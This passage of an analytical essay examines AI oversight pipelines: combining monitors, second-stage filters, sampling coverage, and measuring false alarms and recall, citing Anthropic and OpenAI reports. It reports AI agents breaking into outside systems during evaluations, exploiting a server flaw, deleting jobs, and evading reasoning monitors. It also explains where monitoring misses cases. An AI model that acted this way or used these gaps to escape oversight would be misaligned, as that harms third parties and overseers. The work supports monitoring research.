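A software flaw missed in one scan can also be caught later, because anyone can scan the same code again. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the findings in Anthropic's record before Anthropic reported them. But attackers can run the same scans, so they also get repeated chances to find the flaw.

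### Low precision when a miss would be very costly

The case for accepting many false alarms is strongest when a miss would do a lot of damage. In the running example, reviewing the extra flags from all five monitors takes about 3,300 hours, or $330,000 at $100 an hour. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face incident cost more than that. If even one of the 39 additional hits prevented an incident on that scale, the reviews would pay for themselves. A language model can also do many of these reviews for much less than a person would charge.

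I think this argument is sound as far as it goes, so a precision of 0.2% is not an objection in itself. But the argument requires flags to be evidence of something, and the flags from MultiVer, the four-agent code checker, were not.

It also assumes that a company can always pay for one more review at the same price. Often the number of reviewers is fixed, at least for some months, so each review takes the place of another. Suppose a team can review 5,000 of the running example's transcripts.

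| Queue | Harmful transcripts found in 5,000 reviews |
|---|---|
| Flags from one monitor, in random order | 59 |
| Flags from five monitors under OR, in random order | 20 |
| Flags from five monitors, those with most votes first | 93 |

If reviewers take flags in random order, adding four monitors cuts the number of harmful transcripts they find by two thirds, because the real cases are scattered through a queue five times as long. Sorting the flags by how many monitors raised them more than makes up for this loss when the monitors' errors are independent, but helps less when the errors overlap. An OR rule is therefore dangerous mainly when reviewers see only that a case was flagged, not how many monitors flagged it.

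Anthropic says human triage also limits Glasswing's disclosures, and it hasn't yet had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. A scanner with higher recall wouldn't help these maintainers until they had worked through the queue.

### Rare targets and ignored alarms

Experiments on visual search suggest that a reviewer's chance of recognising a real case depends on how many false alarms came before it, though we have treated the two as independent so far. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence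 effect. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and more readily decide that nothing is there.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

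The prevalence of harmful transcripts that a human reviewer faces is the precision of the flagged queue. In the running example, the OR of five monitors flags 99 harmful transcripts at a precision of 0.4%. If the visual-search figures apply to transcript review, reviewers might miss roughly 30% of these and recognise about 69. The 2-of-5 rule flags only 91, but at a precision of 27% reviewers would miss 7% to 16% and recognise 77 to 85. The stricter rule would then catch more misbehaviour and save nearly all of the reviewing time.

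Reading a transcript differs from glancing at an image, and a reviewer who knows which passage triggered the flag may do much better. These numbers show only that two rules can rank differently after review than they do by the monitors' recall. A company can measure the effect by planting known cases in the queue, which also means reviewers see realistic cases more often.

A related problem is alarm fatigue, in which people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many false ones. Axelsson had little direct evidence of it, but hospital studies have since provided some. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they took longer to respond to an alarm when the patient's monitor had produced more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so other differences between patients and shifts could explain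 part of the delay.

Neither result supports a fixed minimum precision such as Axelsson's 50%. In 2025, curl's team usually sent a first response within an hour, although only a small fraction of the reports were valid vulnerabilities. As the volume grew in 2026, the team kept responding but ran short of time. It had already stopped paying for reports to discourage junk. For a small and committed team, the number of reports seems to matter more than the share that are false. I expect inattention to be the greater risk where each review is quick, dull and rarely finds anything, which describes reviewing AI transcripts better than triaging curl's reports.

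### OpenAI's thousand alerts

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has produced few alerts for people to read. In March 2026 the company said it had run the monitor for five months on tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task). SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

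If the monitor read 20 million trajectories, it raised a moderate alert on one in 20,000. Its false-positive rate at that alert level can't be higher, since the total includes every false alarm. That is at least a hundred times lower than the rate of each monitor in the running example. At ten minutes per alert, one person could read all five months of alerts in about a month, so monitoring a very large volume of traffic doesn't have to produce more alerts than reviewers can handle.

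The number of alerts doesn't reveal the monitor's recall, though. Two very different situations would produce the same queue:

| | Few real cases | Many real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases of moderate severity | 800 | 15,000 |
| Real cases flagged | 750 | 750 |
| False alarms | 250 | 250 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 94% | 5% |

Even a reviewer who judged every alert correctly couldn't tell these apart, because they differ only in transcripts that nobody flagged. The alerts also can't show whether the monitor missed cases in the empty top category. If the monitor catches 60% of the most serious cases, finding none makes it unlikely that there were more than three. If it catches 5%, there could easily have been 50.

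OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. This is useful evidence about recall, but perhaps much weaker for subtle cases, because employees tend to notice conspicuous behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite a more direct figure from Anthropic, which reported catch rates above 80% for its own monitoring. They add that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the later stages, where software summarises the flagged cases and people review them. Those stages largely determine r, and a real case lost there does as much damage as one the monitor never flagged.

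An absence of alerts can also mean that the monitor didn't cover the activity. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, which OpenAI's monitors of its models' written reasoning did not cover. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to such evaluations.

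## Sending flagged cases to a second check

A company can keep the high recall of an OR rule and spare its reviewers thousands of false alarms by first sending the flagged cases to a stricter check. This second check may be a more capable model, a person or a meeting of several people. It can only remove flags, so it never recovers a case that the first stage missed. It also helps much less if it misjudges the same harmless cases as the first stage.

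### How the error rates multiply

Let t₁ and f₁ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first stage. Let t₂ be the share of flagged harmful cases that the second check keeps, and f₂ the share of flagged harmless cases that it keeps. A flag has to survive both stages, so the rates multiply:

end-to-end recall = t₁ × t₂

end-to-end false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The likelihood ratios also multiply, to (t₁/f₁) × (t₂/f₂). This is an AND rule, except that the second stage checks only the cases the first stage flagged. The calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because t₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on those flagged cases alone.

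In the running example, the OR of five monitors flags 99 harmful transcripts and 24,750 harmless ones. If a second check keeps 95% of the harmful transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones, about 94 harmful and 250 harmless transcripts remain flagged, and precision rises from 0.40% to 27.5%. The table shows results for the same check after other first stages.

| First stage | Hits before | False alarms before | Hits after | False alarms after | Final precision |
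|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 60 | 5,000 | 57 | 50 | 53% |
| OR of five | 99 | 24,750 | 94 | 250 | 27.5% |
| 2-of-5 | 91 | 250 | 87 | 2.5 | 97% |

One monitor still gives higher precision than five, but the second check cuts the number of false alarms that come with the extra recall. The second to fifth monitors together add about 507 false alarms per extra hit without the check and 5.3 with it. For the fifth monitor alone, the figure falls from 3,190 to 34.

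In the earlier cost example, where each caught case prevented $20,000 of damage, the company had to stop at three monitors. With the second check, a hit from the fifth monitor costs about $560 in human review, plus $340 for the check to read about 3,400 transcripts if each reading costs ten cents. All five monitors are then worth running.

The 2-of-5 rule does almost as well as the OR rule with a second check. But it relies on the monitors making independent errors, and it discards a flag raised only by a specialist monitor. A second check can confirm such a flag.

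The first stage caps recall. Even a perfect second check behind a single monitor would catch only 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts, because the other 40 never reach it. A developer who trusts the second check should therefore set the first stage to flag more transcripts.

### Harmless cases that fool both stages

The 1% in the example is the share of *flagged* harmless transcripts that the second check keeps. A developer who measures the check on ordinary traffic may get a far lower number, because most ordinary traffic looks nothing like misbehaviour.

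In the earlier example, 1% of harmless transcripts look suspicious to every monitor, and this group accounts for roughly 9,500 of the about 12,000 false alarms raised by the OR of five monitors. Suppose the second check flags half of that group and 0.5% of other harmless transcripts. Its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is 1%, so a developer who applies that rate to the 12,000 false alarms expects about 120 to survive. The actual number is about 4,800. If the check keeps 95% of the 73 hits, precision is 1.4% instead of the expected 37%.

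When one monitor checks another's flags, the overlap that helps is the opposite of what helps under an OR rule. Shared misses do no extra harm, because the first monitor had already missed the case, but every shared false alarm gets through.

The image and sound classifiers from Madani and colleagues shared about twice as many false positives as chance would predict, and the two text classifiers shared about 100 times as many. If two monitors each had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the second would also flag 1% of the first one's false alarms if they overlapped as much as the image and sound classifiers, and 50% if they overlapped as much as the text classifiers. A monitor that reads a different kind of evidence therefore makes a good second check, even though it is a risky addition to an OR rule.

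A second check can also dismiss real cases. Anthropic (2026) tested its monitors on incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Offline monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Such a monitor, used as a second check, would have dismissed a correct flag.

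Anthropic also tested the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code. The classifiers would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth, and the offline monitors would have caught two of the three. Combined with an OR rule, the two systems would have caught two or three of the incidents. In series, where both must flag a case, they would have caught one or two.

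In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs of the model's tools one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the incident. A second check might therefore do better if it sees what happened first and the agent's explanation afterwards, though Anthropic ran the experiment to study the model's reasoning, not to design a monitor.

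Alternatively, the second model can write objections for people to settle, as Transluce's sceptical verifier did. A bad objection took the researchers some time to read but didn't remove a real case. If the verifier could have deleted verdicts on its own, each wrong deletion would have lowered recall.

### Two readers and a meeting

Breast screening in much of Europe has long combined an OR rule with a second check. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists review the images at a consensus meeting and decide whether to call the woman back for further tests.

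In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Any of the three could send a case to the meeting, so the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Cancers found |
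|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI sent more cases to the meeting, but slightly fewer women were called back after it. The extra false alarms mostly took up discussion time and didn't lead to unnecessary hospital visits. The gain in cancers found was modest, at 11 more for the new pair and 19 more for all three readers together. Cancers that all three readers missed never reached the meeting, so the study couldn't count them.

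A later Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to decide how much attention each mammogram received. One radiologist read those that the AI scored as lower risk, and two read those it scored as high risk. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported the first results of the trial, which assigned women to the two groups at random:

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
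| Called back | 861 (2.2%) | 817 (2.0%) |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Precision of a call-back | 28% | 25% |

The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Because the AI also marked suspicious areas in the images, the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work differently.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. Some of these had been visible at screening, while others were new or impossible to see at the time. When all of them are counted as misses, recall for the whole trial was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

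In MASAI, a radiologist still read the mammograms that the AI scored as low risk. In most AI monitoring, a case that the first stage clears gets no further check, so a weak first stage does more harm. Missed cancers also tend to cause symptoms eventually, which made it possible to measure recall, whereas misbehaviour missed in a transcript may never be discovered.

### A cheap check on everything, an expensive one on a few

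Two-stage systems are also popular because they save computing. If the first stage costs c₁ per case and flags a share s of cases, and the second costs c₂ per case, the average cost is:

c₁ + s × c₂

Suppose the first check costs 1 unit per case and the second costs 100. If the first check flags 2% of cases, the average cost is 3 units per case, compared with 100 for running the second check on everything. A false alarm at the first stage leads to only one more machine reading, so many of them are acceptable.

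*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that blocks harmful content. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. Together with other changes, including the use of probes, this cut compute use by a factor of 40 compared with the team's baseline classifier. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

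That refusal rate includes correct refusals. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most one refusal in five could be correct, which is a precision of 20%. That may be acceptable here because a wrong refusal annoys one user, but it would not be acceptable for an alert that starts an investigation.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins is the largest published example of a two-stage search. The company already knew of four incidents, involving seven evaluation runs, and searched about 481 million transcripts for more. These included all the transcripts from its team that tests for dangerous capabilities, along with many other evaluations and records of training environments.

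The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

| | Number | Per known incident |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 481 million | 120 million |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9.2 million | 2.3 million |
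| Known incidents found again | 4 | 1 |

First-stage flags were thus about 2.3 million times as common as serious incidents. Most of them may have correctly indicated internet access, but a web address can appear in a transcript for many innocent reasons. They were false alarms because the search was for serious break-ins and these transcripts contained none.

The first stage could be this crude because it looked for something every such incident requires. A model can't attack an outside company without contacting it, and that usually leaves an address in the record. Such a filter can have very high recall for one type of event but be useless for others. For example, it would not reliably flag an agent that sabotaged work inside its own company.

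Even with perfect recall, the first stage could multiply the odds that a transcript contained an incident by only about 52, because it flagged one transcript in 52. The second stage had to raise those odds far more. If Claude had wrongly kept 1% of the flagged transcripts, people would have had 92,000 to read. At 0.01% they would have had 920, which would take about 150 hours at ten minutes each. For half of the final queue to be real incidents, the second stage could have kept only about one in every 1.3 million harmless transcripts it checked.

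Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test of recall. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time if its misses were independent. Anthropic also knew about these incidents before it started, so they are an easier test than unfamiliar ones would be.

The result also depends on which incidents Anthropic counted as serious. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on data. Anthropic considers these significantly less severe and says they had minimal real-world impact. They are consistent with the September finding of no further serious incidents, but they show that this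 finding didn't rule out other misbehaviour.

### Transcripts that no monitor reads

Anthropic's earlier search had missed the fourth incident for a simpler reason: it left out the transcripts that contained it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in six runs. Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in it.

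The July search could therefore have found at most three of the four incidents, or 75%, even if it made no mistakes on the transcripts it covered. Adding monitors or lowering a threshold would not have helped. Coverage is in effect a stage before the first one, and its rate multiplies in the same way:

end-to-end recall = coverage × t₁ × t₂

Coverage here means the share of harmful cases that the first stage reads. This can be much lower than the share of all traffic it reads, because harmful cases may be concentrated in the traffic it doesn't read.

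The same problem affects routine monitoring, where companies often read only a sample. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, and a security blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates. One monitor reads only the model's output, and the other also reads the prompt. The last column below adds the assumptions that the first stage catches 80% of the harmful calls it reads and that the second keeps 90% of those.

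| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Chance that one harmful call reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% | 72% |
| Impactful tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 18% |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 3.6% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 0.14% |
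| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.014% |

The assumed error rates make little difference in the bottom rows. Perfect monitors would raise the chance from 0.14% to 0.2%, while reading ten times as much traffic would raise it to 1.4%. According to the blog post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

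Long runs are easier to catch than this table suggests, so sampling works best against agents that take a long time to do harm. An agent makes many calls, and its later prompts usually repeat its earlier steps, so a monitor that reads one late call may see much of the run. If each call has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor has a 63% chance of reading at least one call from a run of 500, but only a 4% chance for a run of 20.

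Anthropic's argument that its monitoring is adequate depends partly on harmful attempts being repeated. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the argument is that a model that caused harm would probably try many times, many of those attempts would happen where a monitor could see them, and Anthropic would probably detect at least one and respond. If attempts are independent, a 90% chance of detecting at least one takes 12 attempts when each has an 18% chance of being detected, and about 1,600 when each has a 0.14% chance. The argument is reasonable for frequent, reversible harm in traffic that monitors cover well, but weak elsewhere. Anthropic applies it only to reversible harm and treats irreversible threats separately.

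Some activity was not monitored. The risk report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The offline monitors did not cover the employee's use of AI or the agents that the first agent started. One of those agents deleted a large number of jobs, which staff discovered when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

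The sampling rates are for the period up to mid-July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

### Fifty trajectories a week

At Anthropic, a second stage filters out false positives from the first-stage monitors and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read. OpenAI's monitor produced 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about 46 a week. At ten minutes each, reading 50 trajectories would take a little over eight hours.

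As with OpenAI's alerts, the length of the queue doesn't show how many real cases the monitoring misses. If the first stage catches 80% of real cases, overall recall is 72% if the second stage keeps 90% of those, and 40% if it keeps half.

One way to check is to have the same researchers read a random sample of the cases that the second stage dismissed. Fifty trajectories a week would double their reading and let them check 2,600 dismissals a year. This works better than sampling from all traffic because real cases are more common among first-stage flags.

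### When the second stage is a rule about who sent the message

For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled the record of flags, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts for misuse afterwards. It sorted most of the flagged cases by their source.

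Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. They came from three sources:

| Source | Flagged transcripts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Contractors deliberately testing the safeguards (red-teaming) | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

That is about one flagged transcript per 111,000 exchanges. The share of transcripts that Claude flagged must be higher, because one transcript can contain many exchanges. Staff read all 62 in the last group and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

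Setting aside red-teaming transcripts reduced the queue sharply, and most of them were presumably genuine red-teaming. But a malicious contractor would have had the best cover among these transcripts. According to The Next Web, the risk report concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A rule that dismissed every red-teaming transcript would have missed that person.

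Anthropic partly guarded against this by having staff read 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the 378 red-teaming ones, and they found no clearly concerning misuse in those either. Because the sample was so small, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been real misuse, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have taken about 58 hours at ten minutes each.

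## Measuring error rates that are small enough to matter

Most published tests of monitors are too small to measure the false-positive rates that determine precision when misbehaviour is rare. A company with plenty of traffic can measure these rates fairly cheaply by running its monitors on tens of thousands of ordinary transcripts and reading whatever they flag. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on how many real cases nobody has found.

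### What zero false alarms can show

Suppose a monitor reads n harmless cases and flags none of them. If its false-positive rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any f for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on f of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Harmless cases tested | Upper limit on f with no false alarms | Upper limit on f with one false alarm |
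|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0016% |

Several of the tests in earlier sections had between 100 and 150 harmless cases. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 2% to 3%, or 20,000 to 30,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts. The data validator that Dong tested flagged none of 140 clean samples, but if one sample in 10,000 were faulty, its precision could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%.

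Measuring a false-positive rate takes more data than showing that it is below some limit, because you need false alarms to count. About 100 false alarms give the rate to within roughly 20%. If the rate is 0.01%, getting 100 false alarms means testing about a million harmless cases.

These figures assume independent cases, but transcripts from the same user or project often resemble each other. Suppose a developer collects 100 transcripts from each of 300 users, and false alarms within one user's transcripts have a correlation of 0.1. The 30,000 transcripts then carry about as much information as 2,750 independent ones, and zero false alarms would show only that f is below about 0.11%.

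Published error margins can also be too narrow. Dong simulated the study's method for calculating 95% intervals, using 110 cases drawn from 56 programming problems. When the true rate was 3%, the intervals contained it only about 80% of the time.

### Real cases among the "harmless" ones

A large set of harmless cases is likely to contain some misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. If q is the share of the set that is really misbehaviour, the measured false-positive rate is:

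apparent rate = (1 − q)f + qt

Suppose a developer treats ordinary traffic as harmless, although 0.01% of it is misbehaviour, as in the running example. The table shows the effect on monitors with a recall of 60%.

| True false-positive rate | Apparent rate | Share of "false alarms" that are real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.506% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 0.056% | 11% |
| 0.005% | 0.011% | 55% |
| 0.0005% | 0.0065% | 92% |

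The hidden cases barely affect the apparent false-alarm rates of the monitors in the running example, but they account for most of the apparent false alarms of a very precise monitor, which makes it look less accurate than it is. A developer who required an apparent false-alarm rate of 0.005% could reach it only by making the monitor miss at least half of the real cases.

The remedy is to read the flagged transcripts before counting them as false alarms. This takes little work when the false-positive rate is low, because a monitor with a rate of 0.01% flags only about three of 30,000 harmless transcripts. Correcting the false-positive rate doesn't require reading the rest, because misbehaviour hidden in unflagged transcripts doesn't raise the apparent rate.

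Dong did this for the model that checked short scientific reports, and 8 of its 12 apparent false alarms were real defects that the study had introduced by accident, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. Leaving out those eight reports lowers the false-positive rate from 16% to 6%. An AI agent made these judgements, and no person rated anything in the study, so the corrected figure is uncertain. The difference is still large enough to support Dong's warning that a false-positive rate can measure the evaluator's mistakes instead of the monitor's.

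Checking a flag doesn't always show whether it was right. For 20 supposedly correct functions that the code auditor had flagged, Dong tried to extract test inputs from the auditor's findings and compare each function's output with that of a reference solution. Two functions gave different outputs from the reference and nine gave the same. The other nine findings yielded no valid input, so the test could neither confirm nor refute them.

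A developer comparing monitors should check all their flags in the same way, preferably without knowing which monitor raised each one. If the developer rechecks only one monitor's apparent false alarms, that monitor will seem more precise than the rest.

Label errors can also lower measured recall. If a tenth of the cases in a "harmful" test set are actually harmless, a monitor that catches 60% of real misbehaviour will appear to catch about 54%. This may have happened in Dong's test on scientific programs, since an independent audit of the benchmark found tests that reject correct solutions.

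### Testing recall with invented cases

With 100 real cases, a developer could measure a recall of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. Most developers have fewer than 100 real cases of serious misbehaviour, so they write synthetic ones or ask a model to produce them. The measured recall then depends on how they made the cases.

In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that one of its monitors flagged 72% of one set of synthetic examples and 96% to 97% of two others, so it missed between 3% and 28%. Part of the gap may arise because the 72% was for single outputs and the higher figures were for whole conversations, which can give a monitor several chances to flag something. None of the sets is a random sample of what a misbehaving model would do in Anthropic's real traffic, so averaging the three results would not estimate recall there.

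Anthropic tested the second stage of its monitoring much less. It inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of traffic that had passed through another of its monitors, and the second stage passed four on for human attention. With so few cases, the true share it passes on could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic did not run this test on flags from its other monitor. It also said it regularly changes the second stage's filters without measuring how this affects recall, so even a precise result would soon have been out of date.

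Anthropic described two real incidents that suggest the second stage loses cases. In each, a model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focuses on the most dangerous behaviour. These two failures may be more informative than the four successes, because nobody wrote them as tests.

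### Why staff reports overstate recall

Companies can also check whether a monitor flagged the cases that employees noticed independently. OpenAI's monitor flagged all of them, but this is weaker evidence of high recall if employees and the monitor catch the same obvious cases.

Suppose there are 100 real cases, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. Employees report half of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The monitor catches every obvious case and 10% of the subtle ones. It therefore flags all ten cases that employees reported, although its recall is only 28%.

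Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch. This works if the two catches are independent. Staff reports and monitor flags almost certainly aren't, so the method will overestimate the monitor's recall.

### Reviewing cases that no monitor flagged

Random review of unflagged transcripts avoids both problems, because it finds misbehaviour in its real form and proportions. But it needs huge samples when misbehaviour is rare. By the rule of three, a company would have to review 300,000 unflagged transcripts and find no misbehaviour to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 are misses. If each transcript took ten minutes and cost about $17 to review, this would take 50,000 hours and cost about $5 million.

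In the running example, a single monitor misses 40 harmful transcripts in a million, so a sample of 300,000 would contain about 12 of them, enough for a rough estimate of its recall. The OR of five monitors misses only about one in a million, so the same sample would most likely contain none of its misses.

Smaller samples are useful for common failures. Anthropic's April update says researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the model-based scoring used in training and in behavioural tests, and did not see many important misses. They chose a substantial minority of those transcripts by random sampling or other methods that did not rely on the models' scores. At ten minutes per transcript, a person could read about 300 in fifty hours. Even if the researchers had picked all 300 at random and found no misses, misses could still have made up 1% of the transcripts the scoring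 passed.

A company can find more misses per hour by reading transcripts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose half of the single monitor's 40 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts. Reading a random 3,000 of these would find about six misses, whereas reading 3,000 from all unflagged traffic would probably find none. But this sample doesn't measure the other half of the misses, which include any behaviour that doesn't raise the monitor's score at all.

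A more capable model could read the whole sample of 300,000 at ten cents each, for a total cost of about $30,000, and people would then check only what it flags. This is probably the most practical option, but it would give only a lower limit on the number of misses, because the second model would also miss some misbehaviour.

Privacy is another obstacle to measuring recall. Anthropic has written that human review of unflagged user traffic raises potential privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of current AI products. It therefore has a model summarise individual conversations and then summarise the summaries, partly to find risks that no classifier was trained to detect. The summaries may reveal such risks, but they don't provide an estimate of recall.

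### Planting known cases in the whole pipeline

Developers can test every stage, including the human reviewers, by inserting known cases into real traffic. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people. They note that the US Transportation Security Administration already projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens, and that clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results they don't know.

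They found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI monitors' flags. Such a test could be small. If a company planted five cases a week, it would have 260 after a year, enough to measure an end-to-end recall of 80% to within about five percentage points. At Anthropic, where researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, the planted cases would add at most a tenth to their work.

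As Pistillo and colleagues point out, the result would probably be somewhat too favourable, because reviewers and models behave differently when they suspect a test. It would also depend on how realistic the planted cases are. The test is still worth running, because a pipeline that loses half of the planted cases has an obvious problem, however well its first stage performs.

### What outsiders can learn from company reports

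In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) concludes that outsiders can't judge these systems from what companies publish. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions after they have happened.

GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person, even though later filters may discard them. The test with five transcripts did measure this, but it is far too small to answer the criticism. GovAI's objection to OpenAI is that a monitor can match every staff report and still miss subtle misbehaviour.

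Four of GovAI's five recommendations correspond to quantities in the formula for end-to-end recall or in the rule for when a review is worthwhile. The fifth concerns whether the measurements are valid.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment | Coverage |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Recall of the automated stages together (t₁ × t₂) |
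| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Whether reviewers recognise a real case (part of r) |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Whether they do so in time (also part of r) |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones | Whether the second and third figures apply to real attacks |

Companies have published a few of these figures. Anthropic gives sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic, but Charnock and colleagues note that developers don't disclose what share of all internal agent activity they monitor. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of an incident in which the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reporting only the time to detection would leave out most of the delay before the run ended.

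The list omits false-positive rates and the number of cases sent to reviewers. This is understandable, because GovAI is concerned with missed attacks and the company bears most of the burden of false alarms. But a pipeline could send every synthetic attack to human review by sending everything, and the reviewers would then have no time to recognise the attacks. The second figure therefore needs to be reported with the number of cases sent to reviewers.

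### Describing an ensemble

A developer using an OR rule should run all the monitors on the same cases and report their combined recall and false-positive rate, because the individual monitors' rates leave too wide a range of possible combined rates. For each monitor, the developer should also report the hits and false alarms that no other monitor flagged, so that readers can tell whether removing that monitor would raise or lower precision.

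Dong did part of this for repeated readings. Of the 110 defective functions, 17 were flagged by exactly one of the eight readings. Dividing 17 by 8 × 110 gives 1.93%, the average recall the auditor would lose by skipping one reading. The same calculation on harmless cases gives the false alarms it would avoid. But false alarms raised by only one reading are a small part of an already small rate, so measuring them requires an even larger sample than measuring the union's total rate.

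A developer who can still change the thresholds also needs to know how recall varies with the false-positive rate. The usual summary, AUROC, is the area under the whole ROC curve, and most of that curve covers false-positive rates that nobody could tolerate. Consider two hypothetical monitors that each have an AUROC of 0.95. On both, scores for harmless cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for misbehaviour have a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 1 on the first monitor, and a mean of 3.68 and a standard deviation of 2 on the second.

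| | First monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 22% | 62% |
| Average recall at rates from 0 to 0.1% | 16% | 56% |

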